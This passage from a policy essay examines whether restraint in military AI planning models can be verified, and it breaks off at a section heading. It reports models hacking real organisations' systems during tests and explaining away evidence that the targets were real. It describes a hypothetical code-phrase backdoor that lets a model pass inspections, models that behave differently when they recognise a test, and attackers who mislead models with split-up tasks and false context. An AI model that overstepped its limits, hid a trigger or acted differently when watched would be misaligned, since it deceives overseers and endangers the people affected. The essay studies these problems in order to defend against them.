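Let *p* be the share of such requests for which the model would write the plan. If the tests are independent and resemble the requests that B cares about, the chance of *n* refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent. For large *n*, this bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

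With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/3,000, or one in a thousand. B can be fairly confident that the model does not produce forbidden plans more often than that in response to similar requests. But A could still get a forbidden plan roughly every five days if its pipeline handled 200 requests a day and all of them asked for one.

To lower the bound to one violation in 100,000, the inspectors would need 300,000 tests without a violation. Running that many is quite possible with software, but the tests are rarely all independent.

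In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use across thousands of answers about escalation. But all those answers came from the same 76 scenarios, which the researchers varied by changing the countries and adding sentences, asking each version five times. Because answers within a scenario tend to be similar, the researchers treated the scenario as the unit of analysis. If one answer fully determined the others in its scenario, the sample size would effectively be 76, and the upper bound on the rate of nuclear use would be 3/76, or about 4 percent. If the answers were fully independent, the bound would be a small fraction of 1 percent. The right figure is somewhere in between, and inspectors would have to estimate how strongly the answers are correlated before they could quote any bound.

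The 3/*n* bound covers the average rate at which the model would comply if A asked each question once, but A owns the model and can ask again. If the model complies at random one time in a thousand, A has a 95 percent chance of getting its plan within 3,000 attempts (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). Models do vary between runs. In the same benchmark, all five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Unless something outside the model limits A's attempts, B should worry less about the average rate than about whether any wording, tried often enough, produces the plan.

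Failures are easier to interpret. If the model writes one plan for an unprovoked attack, B knows that this model can write such plans. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) similarly argues that wargames with language models can expose failures but cannot serve as a safety case, an auditable argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It adds that ordinary benchmarks cannot establish safety in these settings either.

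### Why wartime requests may not resemble the tests

This arithmetic is valid only if the requests in a war would be like those in the tests. An experiment with translated prompts shows that even a small change in the requests can break that assumption.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refuse to answer direct questions about nuclear use. In one scenario, the country was already winning, so a nuclear strike was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in none of 30 runs when the prompt was in Japanese, which gives an upper bound of about 10 percent on its launch rate. With the same prompt in English, it launched in 12 of 30 runs, or 40 percent. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised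 this to 93 percent. The bound from the Japanese runs was correct for Japanese prompts, but an inspector who applied it to English prompts would have greatly underestimated the launch rate.

Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition, so the language made little difference to them. The models that sometimes held back most needed careful testing, because their restraint depended on the wording.

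Time pressure can matter as much as language. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time when there was no deadline and every time when there was one. In one game with a deadline, it signalled and threatened for 18 turns but mostly acted with restraint, then chose an expanded nuclear campaign on the 19th. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the story. His advice to test models under different time limits still seems right, since A's officers would be planning under time pressure.

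A model's advice can also depend on which countries are in the scenario. Jensen and colleagues found that models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea, and in 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the two countries' actual doctrines, but B should still include real countries when it tests A's model. Most of the earlier studies used only invented ones.

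Whether a model refuses may depend on how much of an attack it is asked to carry out. In *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, tested whether recent models would look for people and targets in drone and satellite images. It found that refusals were uncommon, although the same models typically refuse to decide on a strike. If B's inspectors asked only for complete attack plans, they would see the models refuse and would not learn that the same models help find targets.

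B can put most of this into its tests. It can write them in A's language, with real country names, tight deadlines and narrow tasks. But it cannot copy what it has never seen, such as A's classified message formats, its databases and its standing instructions to the model. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model in service, with its own instructions, documents and tools, may behave differently from the one they tested. A could show B its formats, databases and instructions, but that would reveal how A plans to fight.

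The wartime requests may differ from the test requests by design, because A writes them after the tests are over and knows what the tests covered. Inspectors who sampled missiles under New START did not face this problem, because the number of warheads on a missile did not depend on who asked or how they phrased the question.

### What if the model recognises the test?

Test scenarios often have features that real requests lack, such as invented countries, tidy lists of options and a crisis described in one page. A model that picked up on these features could refuse in tests and comply in service, even if no one intended it to.

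A could also arrange this deliberately by training the model to drop its restraint whenever a request contained a particular code phrase. The model would refuse all 3,000 of B's requests, since none of them would contain the phrase. A would be using the same file that the inspectors tested, so the fingerprint would match and attestation would correctly confirm that this file was running. B would wrongly conclude that the model was reliably restrained, even though every step of the procedure had worked.

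Partial recognition weakens the statistics. If the model recognised 90 percent of the 3,000 tests and always refused in those, only the other 300 would provide evidence about its behaviour in service. The bound on its violation rate would then rise from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, or up to 1,000 violations in 100,000 requests. If the model recognised every test, there would be no bound. The inspectors would see 3,000 refusals in each case, so they could not tell from the refusals alone how many tests the model had recognised.

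A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. Touchent told the models that they were advising in an academic simulation, and a model might launch more freely in a game than it would with real weapons. Rivera and colleagues tried to avoid this by telling the models that their actions had real consequences and not mentioning a simulation, but a model could still have guessed that it was in one. So the published crisis games may exaggerate how aggressive models would be, while a treaty's tests are more likely to understate it, because A wants a clean result.

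The best remedy would be to test with requests that A has used. Inspectors could pick some at random from the machine's records and run them again on a trusted copy, to check that the model gave the recorded answers. Baker and colleagues include this kind of re-running among their methods, though mainly to confirm what a data centre has been computing. For a planning model, it would expose real war plans to the checking machine. As long as peace lasted, it would also cover only peacetime requests.

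### Can inspectors look inside the model?

If a model's answers are unreliable evidence, inspectors can examine how it produces them. The easiest way is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which carries some information. In Touchent's English runs of the scenario where the strike was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 cases where its reasoning used moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. He does not claim that the moral language caused the restraint.

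A model's written reasoning can also mislead inspectors. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then escalated dramatically on the same turn. GPT-5.2 described its expanded nuclear campaign as "controlled".

Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. In principle, it could help where ordinary testing fails. If researchers found that a model processed B's test questions differently from A's real requests, or reacted strongly to an odd phrase, inspectors would have good reason to distrust the clean results and write new tests.

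As of 2026, though, such a finding would give inspectors a lead to follow up but would not settle whether A had complied. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. They do not think interpretability is mature enough to provide conclusive evidence that AI experts would generally accept. Under the INF Treaty, the two sides agreed in advance which neutron readings meant opening a canister. No comparable threshold exists for patterns of activity inside a network. If B's experts said that a pattern showed willingness to plan an attack, A's experts could disagree, and the two sides would have no accepted way to resolve the dispute.

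Interpretability also requires more access than ordinary testing. Inspectors can question a model without seeing its weights, but to study its internal workings they need either the weights or a trusted machine that runs their analysis for them. A state that hesitates to let a rival question its planning model will be even more reluctant to allow this access.

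## How can a force act aggressively when its models are restrained?

Even if perfect tests showed State B that State A's planning model would refuse every request it recognised as an unprovoked attack, A could still attack. The model does one of five jobs in A's pipeline, and A's government can get that job done without the model or by giving the model requests that contain nothing to refuse.

Engineers who study accidents know a version of this problem. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies their methods to AI, treats safety as a property of a whole system rather than of its components, and notes that many accidents happen while everything in the system works as intended. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in simulated credit decisions, where changing the order in which the same models consulted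 one another changed how many applicants they approved. State A is a harder case than an accident, because its planners would be looking for ways to make a force act aggressively with restrained models.

### Four routes to the strike

The simplest way is for people to do the step that the model refuses. A's staff officers write the plans themselves, at 20 a day instead of 200. Armies planned wars of aggression long before they had computers, so this remains possible as long as A keeps officers who can do the work. It might become harder if A let its planning staff shrink after the model took over. But A would have good reason to keep some planners, since networks fail in wartime.

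A can also hand the step to other software, as the Pentagon did in 2026 when it switched from one supplier's models to another's. Substitutes are available. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list five American command-and-control systems, from five different developers, among the military AI systems publicly known by 2024. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argue that rival states can match the most advanced models within months. A planner for routine strikes may not need a model that advanced.

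A force may get around a restrained model by using another model for just one decision. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, some drones of the kind used in Ukraine carry a small vision model on a cheap onboard computer to decide in a split second whether something is a target, while everything else happens in the cloud. A large cloud model's refusal to make that decision would not stop such a drone, because the onboard model makes it.

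A can still use the restrained model to plan an attack by dividing the task into separate requests, one for flight times, another for fuel, and a third for a timetable that fits them together. Each is routine staff work that A also needs in peacetime. The requests form an attack plan only in combination, and no part of the software processes that combination.

Finally, A can give the model false or incomplete information. Under the scenarios that the two states agreed on, the model should plan a strike on the radar station if B has already attacked. But the model relies entirely on A to tell it whether B has attacked. If A falsely reports an attack, the model writes the plan and behaves exactly as both states wanted it to. A may not even have to lie, because it could ask for contingency plans in case B attacks, as most armed forces do, and then use them without waiting for B to attack.

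Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that the attackers in a 2025 hacking campaign had both split their work into small tasks that looked innocent and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic suspects that a state sponsored the campaign. A government with its own copy of a model would be in a stronger position than these hackers, because no outside company would be watching its requests.

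### The pipeline as a graph

Drawing the pipeline makes it easier to see what a refusal can block. Each step is a point, and an arrow connects two points if one can pass its work to the other. State A has two paths from order to strike:

- order → sensor analysis → target nomination → planning model → human approval → weapon release → strike
- order → sensor analysis → target nomination → staff officers → human approval → weapon release → strike

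Let *C* be the set of restrained points, and assume for now that each of them stops every unprovoked attack that reaches it. Then *C* prevents the strike if and only if every path from order to strike passes through at least one point in *C*. Mathematicians call such a set a vertex cut. If a path avoids *C*, A can follow it to the end without being refused; otherwise, every attempt reaches a point in *C*, which stops it.

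The approval stage is a vertex cut by itself, and so are the planning model and the staff officers together. The planning model alone is not, because the second path goes around it. By a theorem Karl Menger proved in 1927, the smallest number of points that B would need to have restrained equals the largest number of paths from order to strike that share no intermediate point. A's two paths share four points, so one well-chosen restraint could be enough. But if A's navy had its own sensors, planners, approving officers and weapons, no single point would lie on every path, and B would need at least two restrained points.

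This depends on B having a complete drawing, and A drew the one it has. B would have to know every path that A could open in time for an attack. Silos took months to dig, but A's engineers might connect a second planner to the approval stage in a day. The first model's fingerprint would not change, because the connections are outside the model file. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the same point in general terms, that one model can have different consequences when its permissions, tools or users change.

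The other assumption, that a restrained model stops every attack that reaches it, fails when the attack is disguised. People and substitute software bypass the model, but the model itself can help with an attack it doesn't recognize if it sees only part of the task or is given a false picture of the situation. B's 3,000 tests without a failure don't show how often the model would help with a disguised attack, because each test openly asked for an unprovoked one.

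B therefore needs every path to pass through a point that can recognize when it is handling an attack and would then refuse, which is a stricter condition than a vertex cut. State A has no obvious point of this kind. Its model would refuse, but often cannot recognize an attack. The approving officer probably can, since he is likely to know whether the country is already at war, but he takes orders from the people who want the attack.

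Putting several restrained models on each path helps less if they fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines this problem for the layers of protection that developers put around AI. Suppose two models check each plan, and each misses one attack in ten. If their misses are independent, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. But if both models rely on the same report that B has attacked, a false report misleads both, and the second check adds almost no protection.

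### When is a 90 percent cut enough?

The graph shows whether a path exists, but not how much can pass along it. A defender of restrained models could therefore reply that the model's refusal still matters. It cuts A from 200 plans a day to 20, and that 90 percent cut may prevent an attack that depends on speed or scale, even though a path remains.

Whether it does depends on how many plans the attack needs and how long each plan stays usable. A plan to hit a bridge may stay usable for a year, while a plan to hit a mobile missile launcher may be out of date in two days. If A writes *r* plans a day and each stays usable for *L* days, A can have at most *r* × *L* usable plans at once. For mobile launchers, the limit is 400 plans with the model and 40 without it.

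| What the attack needs | With the model (200 a day) | Staff only (20 a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 plan | Ready the same day | Ready the same day |
| 300 plans, each usable for a year | Ready in 2 days | Ready in 15 days |
| 300 plans, each usable for two days | Ready in 2 days | Never ready, because at most 40 are usable at once |

The reply is right about an attack on 300 mobile launchers, because A's staff could work for months without the model and still not be ready to hit them all at once. If B's ability to retaliate depends on those launchers, the model's refusal protects what B cares about most, although A still has a way to act aggressively.

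For 300 bridges and airfields, the refusal delays A by only about two weeks. The delay helps B if B can detect the preparations or if A has to act quickly in a crisis. Otherwise, A's staff can write the plans during a calm period and store them until they are needed. The refusal doesn't protect B at all when one strike is enough, as it might be if A wanted to kill B's head of government or use a single nuclear weapon.

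Military planners publish little about how much AI speeds up their work, so the nearest evidence comes from hacking. In the 2025 campaign, Claude surveyed a target's systems in a fraction of the time human hackers would have needed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes individuals and small groups attacking many victims in campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. In one Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, the human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the automated workflows. These cases support the premise of the reply, that an attacker would lose a great deal of capacity without the model. In all of them, however, the attackers got the model's help. A strike, unlike a hacking campaign, also needs aircraft and munitions, which no model can supply.

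Even for large attacks on mobile targets, the 90 percent figure holds only if staff officers are A's only alternative. If A had a second planner that produced 150 plans a day, the refusal would cut A's output by only a quarter. If A misled the restrained model instead, A's output might not fall at all.

For the model's refusal to cut A's strikes by 90 percent, planning also has to be the slowest stage. If a single officer approves the plans and spends half an hour on each, the officer gets through 20 in a ten-hour shift, and A could launch 20 strikes a day whether or not the model refused. The refusal has its full effect only if approval is quick, which is also when approval restrains A least.

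Once A has attacked and B has hit back, A can also truthfully tell its model that B's forces are striking A's territory. A model trained to refuse unprovoked attacks may then go back to writing 200 plans a day. To prevent this, the developers would have to train the model to recall or infer who started the war, but A would control the records it used. The refusal therefore mostly limits A's opening attack. This still helps B, which fears a surprise attack, but it will not keep the rest of the war small.

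### Is safety a property of the model?

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes the best-known general argument against relying on the model. One of its examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into giving away passwords or installing harmful software. The email itself is ordinary. It might mention a deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The harm is in the page behind the link, which isn't shown to the model that writes the email. To ensure that their model never wrote a phishing email, developers would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

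The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues further that an attacker can combine steps that are harmless by themselves, and that the information about how they fit together is in the attacker's own software. A model that judges each step separately will therefore either refuse useful work or fail to stop the attacker.

State A's planning model is in much the same position as the model that writes emails, because a plan to destroy a radar station does not show who attacked first.

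Giving the model more context, such as A's intelligence reports and its government's orders, might help, but A would still decide what went into those files. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this breaks the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that gives each program access only to what its job requires. A's security officers would probably object too, because a planning model with access to everything would be a valuable target for B's spies.

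Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should be downstream of the model, where attackers use its output. Against phishing, these are email filters and lists of dangerous websites. This part of their argument does not apply well to arms control. The targets of phishing, or their email providers, run the filters, but A runs every step after the model in its own pipeline, and the first downstream defence that B controls is its air defence. Their argument is a good reason for B not to rely on the model, but B cannot move the check downstream as an email provider can.

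They also limit their claim. The 2024 essay is mainly about misuse, and it makes exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. *AI as Normal Technology* does not cover military AI. They support training models to refuse, partly because it creates friction for casual attackers. The launcher example shows that friction can sometimes stop a state as well.

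Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some protections make sense in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, so blanket statements either way do not help. This seems right, and it suggests sorting military requests by how much context a model needs to judge them. Killing prisoners is unlawful whoever started the war, so a model can refuse to plan it without knowing how the war began. Applying a ban on aggression does require knowing how the war began, so the ban is among the hardest limits to build into a model.

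Another objection is that a model's safety need not depend on its judgement. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes alignment, which often depends on context and preferences, from hard limits that should hold even when someone tries to get around them. If developers could remove a capability from a model, it would not matter what A told the model. This could work for capabilities that A is willing to give up entirely, such as helping with biological weapons, but not for strike planning, which A wants to keep for its own defence.

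### What the model believes about its situation

Recent incidents show how much a model's restraint can depend on how it interprets its situation. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The models had mistakenly been told that they had no internet access and were working in a simulation, when a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

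Anthropic first reported in July that the models seemed to have believed what they were told. Its September assessment corrected this, finding that the models had seen considerable evidence that the systems were real and tended to interpret it in ways that let them continue the task. When Claude Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence separately, it judged 79 percent to be from real systems, but it almost never said so during the incident.

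The models' beliefs about their situation still made a large difference. When Anthropic reran part of one incident, an internal research model stopped its attack every time it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, and never when it stated that the internet was simulated. Mythos 5 mostly stood down when told unambiguously that the systems were real. Weaker signs made it more willing to admit that it might be doing harm, but did not change what it did. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was within the exercise's scope. It went ahead with the attack much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised it.

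State A's planning model would depend on the same kinds of fact: whether the war is real, whether B struck first, and who authorised the plan. A could mislead it about any of them. Calling a real attack an exercise would not look odd, because armed forces regularly rehearse attacks, and a model that refused to take part in exercises would be of little use.

B's inspectors already had to worry that the model would behave better if it recognised a test. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, cites evidence that models do this. In some tests for misbehaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. A's model might therefore refuse during an inspection because it recognised the test, and comply in a war because it mistook the war for an exercise.

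These were hacking exercises, and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, its newer models took a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would have done on real systems. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

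The incidents can also support an argument for checking models. In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats the important failure as one of alignment, because the models should have known that their targets were real. A more careful model would have weighed the evidence fairly and stopped. That criticism is fair, but a more careful model would give B only limited protection. The models in these incidents had that evidence because they had reached the real internet. A planning model on a closed military network sees only what A puts there, so however carefully it reasoned, it might have no way to discover that B had not attacked.

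The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to Narayanan and Kapoor on different grounds. It accepts that outside controls are useful while AI is close to human ability, but expects them to fail against much more capable systems. It compares the problem to espionage, where the CIA no doubt has excellent computer security but still has to worry that its own employees might be Russian spies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of important decisions, so they consider this danger speculative.

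If the AI Futures Project is right, B has a second reason to care about A's model. A very capable model might start or widen a war without orders from A's government. A model's refusal cannot stop a government that wants to attack, because the government can use people or other software, divide the task, or give the model false information. But A's government would have no reason to help its model start a war it doesn't want. Tests of whether the model acts without orders would therefore benefit both A and B, and A has less reason to cheat on them.

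## What did the Pentagon's 2026 disputes with AI companies show?

No state has yet tried to verify restraint in a rival's military AI, but in 2026 two American companies tried to hold their own government to limits on how it used their models. The Pentagon ejected Anthropic for refusing to drop two prohibitions from its terms of use. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, signed an agreement for similar work and announced that it could verify its own limits. This is the best-documented real attempt to restrain military AI at several levels, and much of the evidence is now in court records because Anthropic sued.

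### Two red lines and "all lawful purposes"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

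In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include such a clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The supply chain risk label is meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems.

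Anthropic's chief executive refused, and *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives a different kind of reason for each red line. Some of the surveillance he objected to is legal. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he considered current models too unreliable. He thought such weapons might one day be critical for defence, and had offered to help make them more reliable.

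On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI announced its own agreement hours later.

Neither red line would have reassured State B. A model could plan an entire surprise attack without spying on Americans or firing a weapon by itself, and Amodei said the military already used Claude for operational planning. The dispute still shows how hard it is to check any limit on military AI, even one much narrower than a ban on aggression.

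### The five layers of OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced three red lines, ruling out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes five layers of protection for these red lines.

| Layer | What OpenAI described | What it could restrain |
|---|---|---|
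| Model training | No models without safety training | What the model agrees to do |
| Classifiers | Software that OpenAI runs and updates to detect forbidden uses | Requests and answers that look forbidden |
| Cloud-only deployment | Models run in data centres, never on drones or other devices | Where the model can run |
| Cleared staff | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances | Uses that the staff notice |
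| Contract terms | All lawful purposes, with some exceptions, and a right to end the contract after a violation | Uses that the exceptions cover |

OpenAI argued that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. That may well be true of the number of layers. But OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic rejected, so how much the agreement restricts military use depends largely on the exceptions to that wording.

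The exception for weapons is narrower than the red line, which rules out any use of OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons. The published contract text rules out independently directing them only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it prohibits nothing where no rule requires human control. As Transformer points out, the Pentagon directive that the contract cites does not ban autonomous weapons. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

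OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when the parties signed it, so the Pentagon cannot widen the permitted uses by changing its rules later. That would protect against future changes but would not limit what the existing rules already allow.

After criticism of the surveillance terms, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a sentence on 2 March saying that nobody shall "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI called that word a "get out of jail free card" in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, said in the same article that OpenAI could settle such doubts only by releasing the contract. The company has published only excerpts of it.

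### Can OpenAI verify its red lines?

OpenAI's strongest claim is that its set-up lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". This is plausible for anything that passes through its own servers. If an officer openly asked a model to steer an armed drone towards a person, a classifier could flag the request and a security-cleared employee could read it. If users found a wording that the classifier missed, OpenAI could update the classifier.

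The Intercept questioned how a few experts could oversee an organisation with more than 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff. The Pentagon's size alone does not make the task impossible. Suppose it sent a million requests a day, ten of them forbidden, and a classifier caught nine of the ten but also flagged one in every thousand harmless requests. That would produce about 1,009 alerts a day, which eleven people working eight-hour shifts could read at five minutes each. These numbers are invented, and a worse classifier would require far more readers.

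The content of the alerts is a bigger problem. *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance* (Field, 2026), a report for The Verge, drew on a source who knew about the companies' negotiations with the Pentagon. In the passage that Transformer quotes, the source objected that classifiers could not confirm whether a human had reviewed the AI's decision to attack before the strike.

In State A's pipeline, a classifier attached to the planning model would receive the same 200 plans each day whether the approving officer studied each one, approved them all unread or was absent. An alarm would be equally likely in all three cases, so neither an alarm nor the lack of one would be evidence about what the officer did. A more accurate classifier would have the same problem, because the evidence is in another part of the pipeline.

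OpenAI has responded publicly that its layers work together and that its staff "in the loop" give extra assurance. Staff could fill this gap if they could inspect approval records or watch officers at work, but OpenAI mentions no right to do either in its account.

Field's source also said that if the government decided an action was legal, OpenAI's classifiers would not be allowed to block it. OpenAI says it keeps full control over its safety software. Sam Altman, its chief executive, reportedly told staff the company does not "get to make operational decisions". These statements are compatible if OpenAI can decide what its classifiers flag but cannot stop an operation that the government considers lawful. In that case, OpenAI could still verify restraint, since verification only requires detecting violations, but it could not enforce restraint.

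OpenAI can therefore probably verify where its models run and what users ask them to do, but it cannot verify from its own servers that a human controls the weapons, because that depends on what the military does with the models' answers.

### Does keeping a model in the cloud keep it out of weapons?

A cloud model runs in a data centre, while an edge model runs on the drone or other device itself. Of OpenAI's five layers, the cloud-only rule is the easiest for the company to check, because it runs the models and should know where the weights are. Like a limit on missile launchers, the rule is relatively easy to check but restricts only a proxy for the danger, in this case the location of the weights.

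Anthropic had considered the same arrangement and rejected it. According to Ross Andersen's report in The Atlantic, the company reasoned that the distinction between cloud and edge had become "less a wall and more of a gradient". Drones can connect through mesh networks, in which devices pass data to one another, and these networks can include cloud data centres. A military will want to keep its drones connected to the most powerful models for as long as it can. The Pentagon is also working to move computing closer to the fighting through a cloud programme, according to The Decoder.

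OpenAI answers that fully autonomous weapons need a model running on the weapon itself, which its contract does not cover. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, is fairly sympathetic to this view. He told Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that weapons that attack without human intervention generally have to work without a data link, and that some Ukrainian drones already finish their attacks on their own when Russian jamming cuts the connection. A model that runs only in the cloud cannot guide a drone that has lost contact with it.

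Horowitz's argument holds for the final seconds of an attack, but the cloud model may already have chosen the targets by then. Suppose State A's cloud model ranks targets overnight and sends the list to drones that each carry a small vision model. The drones take off, lose contact, recognise the listed vehicles and destroy them. The cloud model was never inside a weapon, so A has kept to the cloud-only rule, even if no officer read the list. Field's source described the same danger, that OpenAI's models could power everything up to the trigger with no guarantee that a human oversees the last step.

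Horowitz worries more about senior commanders trusting AI tools too much than about drones escaping control. A cloud-only rule does nothing about the first risk, because those tools already run in the cloud.

### What could Anthropic see after it delivered Claude?

Anthropic had even less information to rely on than OpenAI. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that once Claude is on the Pentagon's classified systems, the company cannot access it, see how the military uses it, alter it, or switch it off. Anthropic can influence the model only before deployment.

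The district court later found the following facts undisputed. Monitoring software on Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the software cannot intervene. Anthropic also cannot update a deployed model the way other companies update their programs. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it.

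The court called the two red lines a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not tell from its own systems whether, or how often, the Pentagon crossed them. Amodei said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the red lines had not held back the military's use of Claude, but this is weak evidence that the Pentagon respected them, because Anthropic knew so little about that use.

Without logs, a supplier has to rely on what people tell it, which also caused trouble. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to another software supplier, had questioned the use of the company's technology in a military operation. The court could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about performance, legality or something else, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Michael still listed the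 episode among his reasons for calling the company a risk.

Michael's memo also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic's lack of access is a good answer to this concern, but it also prevented the company from verifying anything. But a supplier can monitor a model without controlling it. The Pentagon could have sent Anthropic a regular count of high-risk prompts, which the software was already scoring, without letting it change the model. Even a count might reveal something about the pace of operations, but Anthropic already had clearance for top secret work.

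### A model with "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* raised questions about OpenAI's model training. It reported on a contract document obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The document required OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models", defined as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had accepted an expanded version of the contract with the same version number.

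OpenAI denied ever agreeing to this language. Its spokesman said the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft and that the Pentagon had removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase was not in any active contract with the company.

When The Intercept asked whether the document was the final agreement, the Justice Department attorney handling the lawsuit first confirmed that it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the attorney withdrew the confirmation. Days later, the attorney said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. The version that OpenAI signed on 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government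 blacked out all of the section's text.

The documents show that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses. They do not settle whether OpenAI agreed to supply one.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant a model with few or no safeguards. It could also be more innocent. If one request in 10,000 is forbidden, a model that refuses exactly those requests has a refusal rate of 0.01 percent. Government users also have good reasons to dislike refusals. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem.

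Someone would have to test the military model on forbidden requests to find out which meaning is right. Testing the public version is a poor substitute. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, but the Pentagon had asked for a different model.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified settings, according to Fortune (2026). The systems that used it included the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines battlefield information and recommends actions to commanders. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told all parts of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a period that would have ended on 1 September.

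Michael told reporters on 10 September that the move was "about 90%" complete for the military's classified systems, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He did not explain how he had measured the share. He said the work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved "months ago", and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. Maven's users now had ChatGPT and Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. He said they liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

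Maven itself stayed in use. If "months ago" means at least two months, the Pentagon took no more than about four months to replace the model inside one of its main command systems. A foreign inspector who had spent the spring testing Claude would have been studying a model that Maven no longer used, and would have had to start again whether the new models were more restrained or less.

The switch also shows that a supplier's refusal can cause temporary problems for a government. Hegseth called Anthropic a security risk but wanted it to keep providing its services for up to six months, because the Pentagon had no replacement ready. In Fortune, Michael recalled a "whoa moment" when the department's leaders realised how dependent they were on one company. He now wants several suppliers, which would leave each with less power to impose limits.

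### The Pentagon's case for letting the law decide

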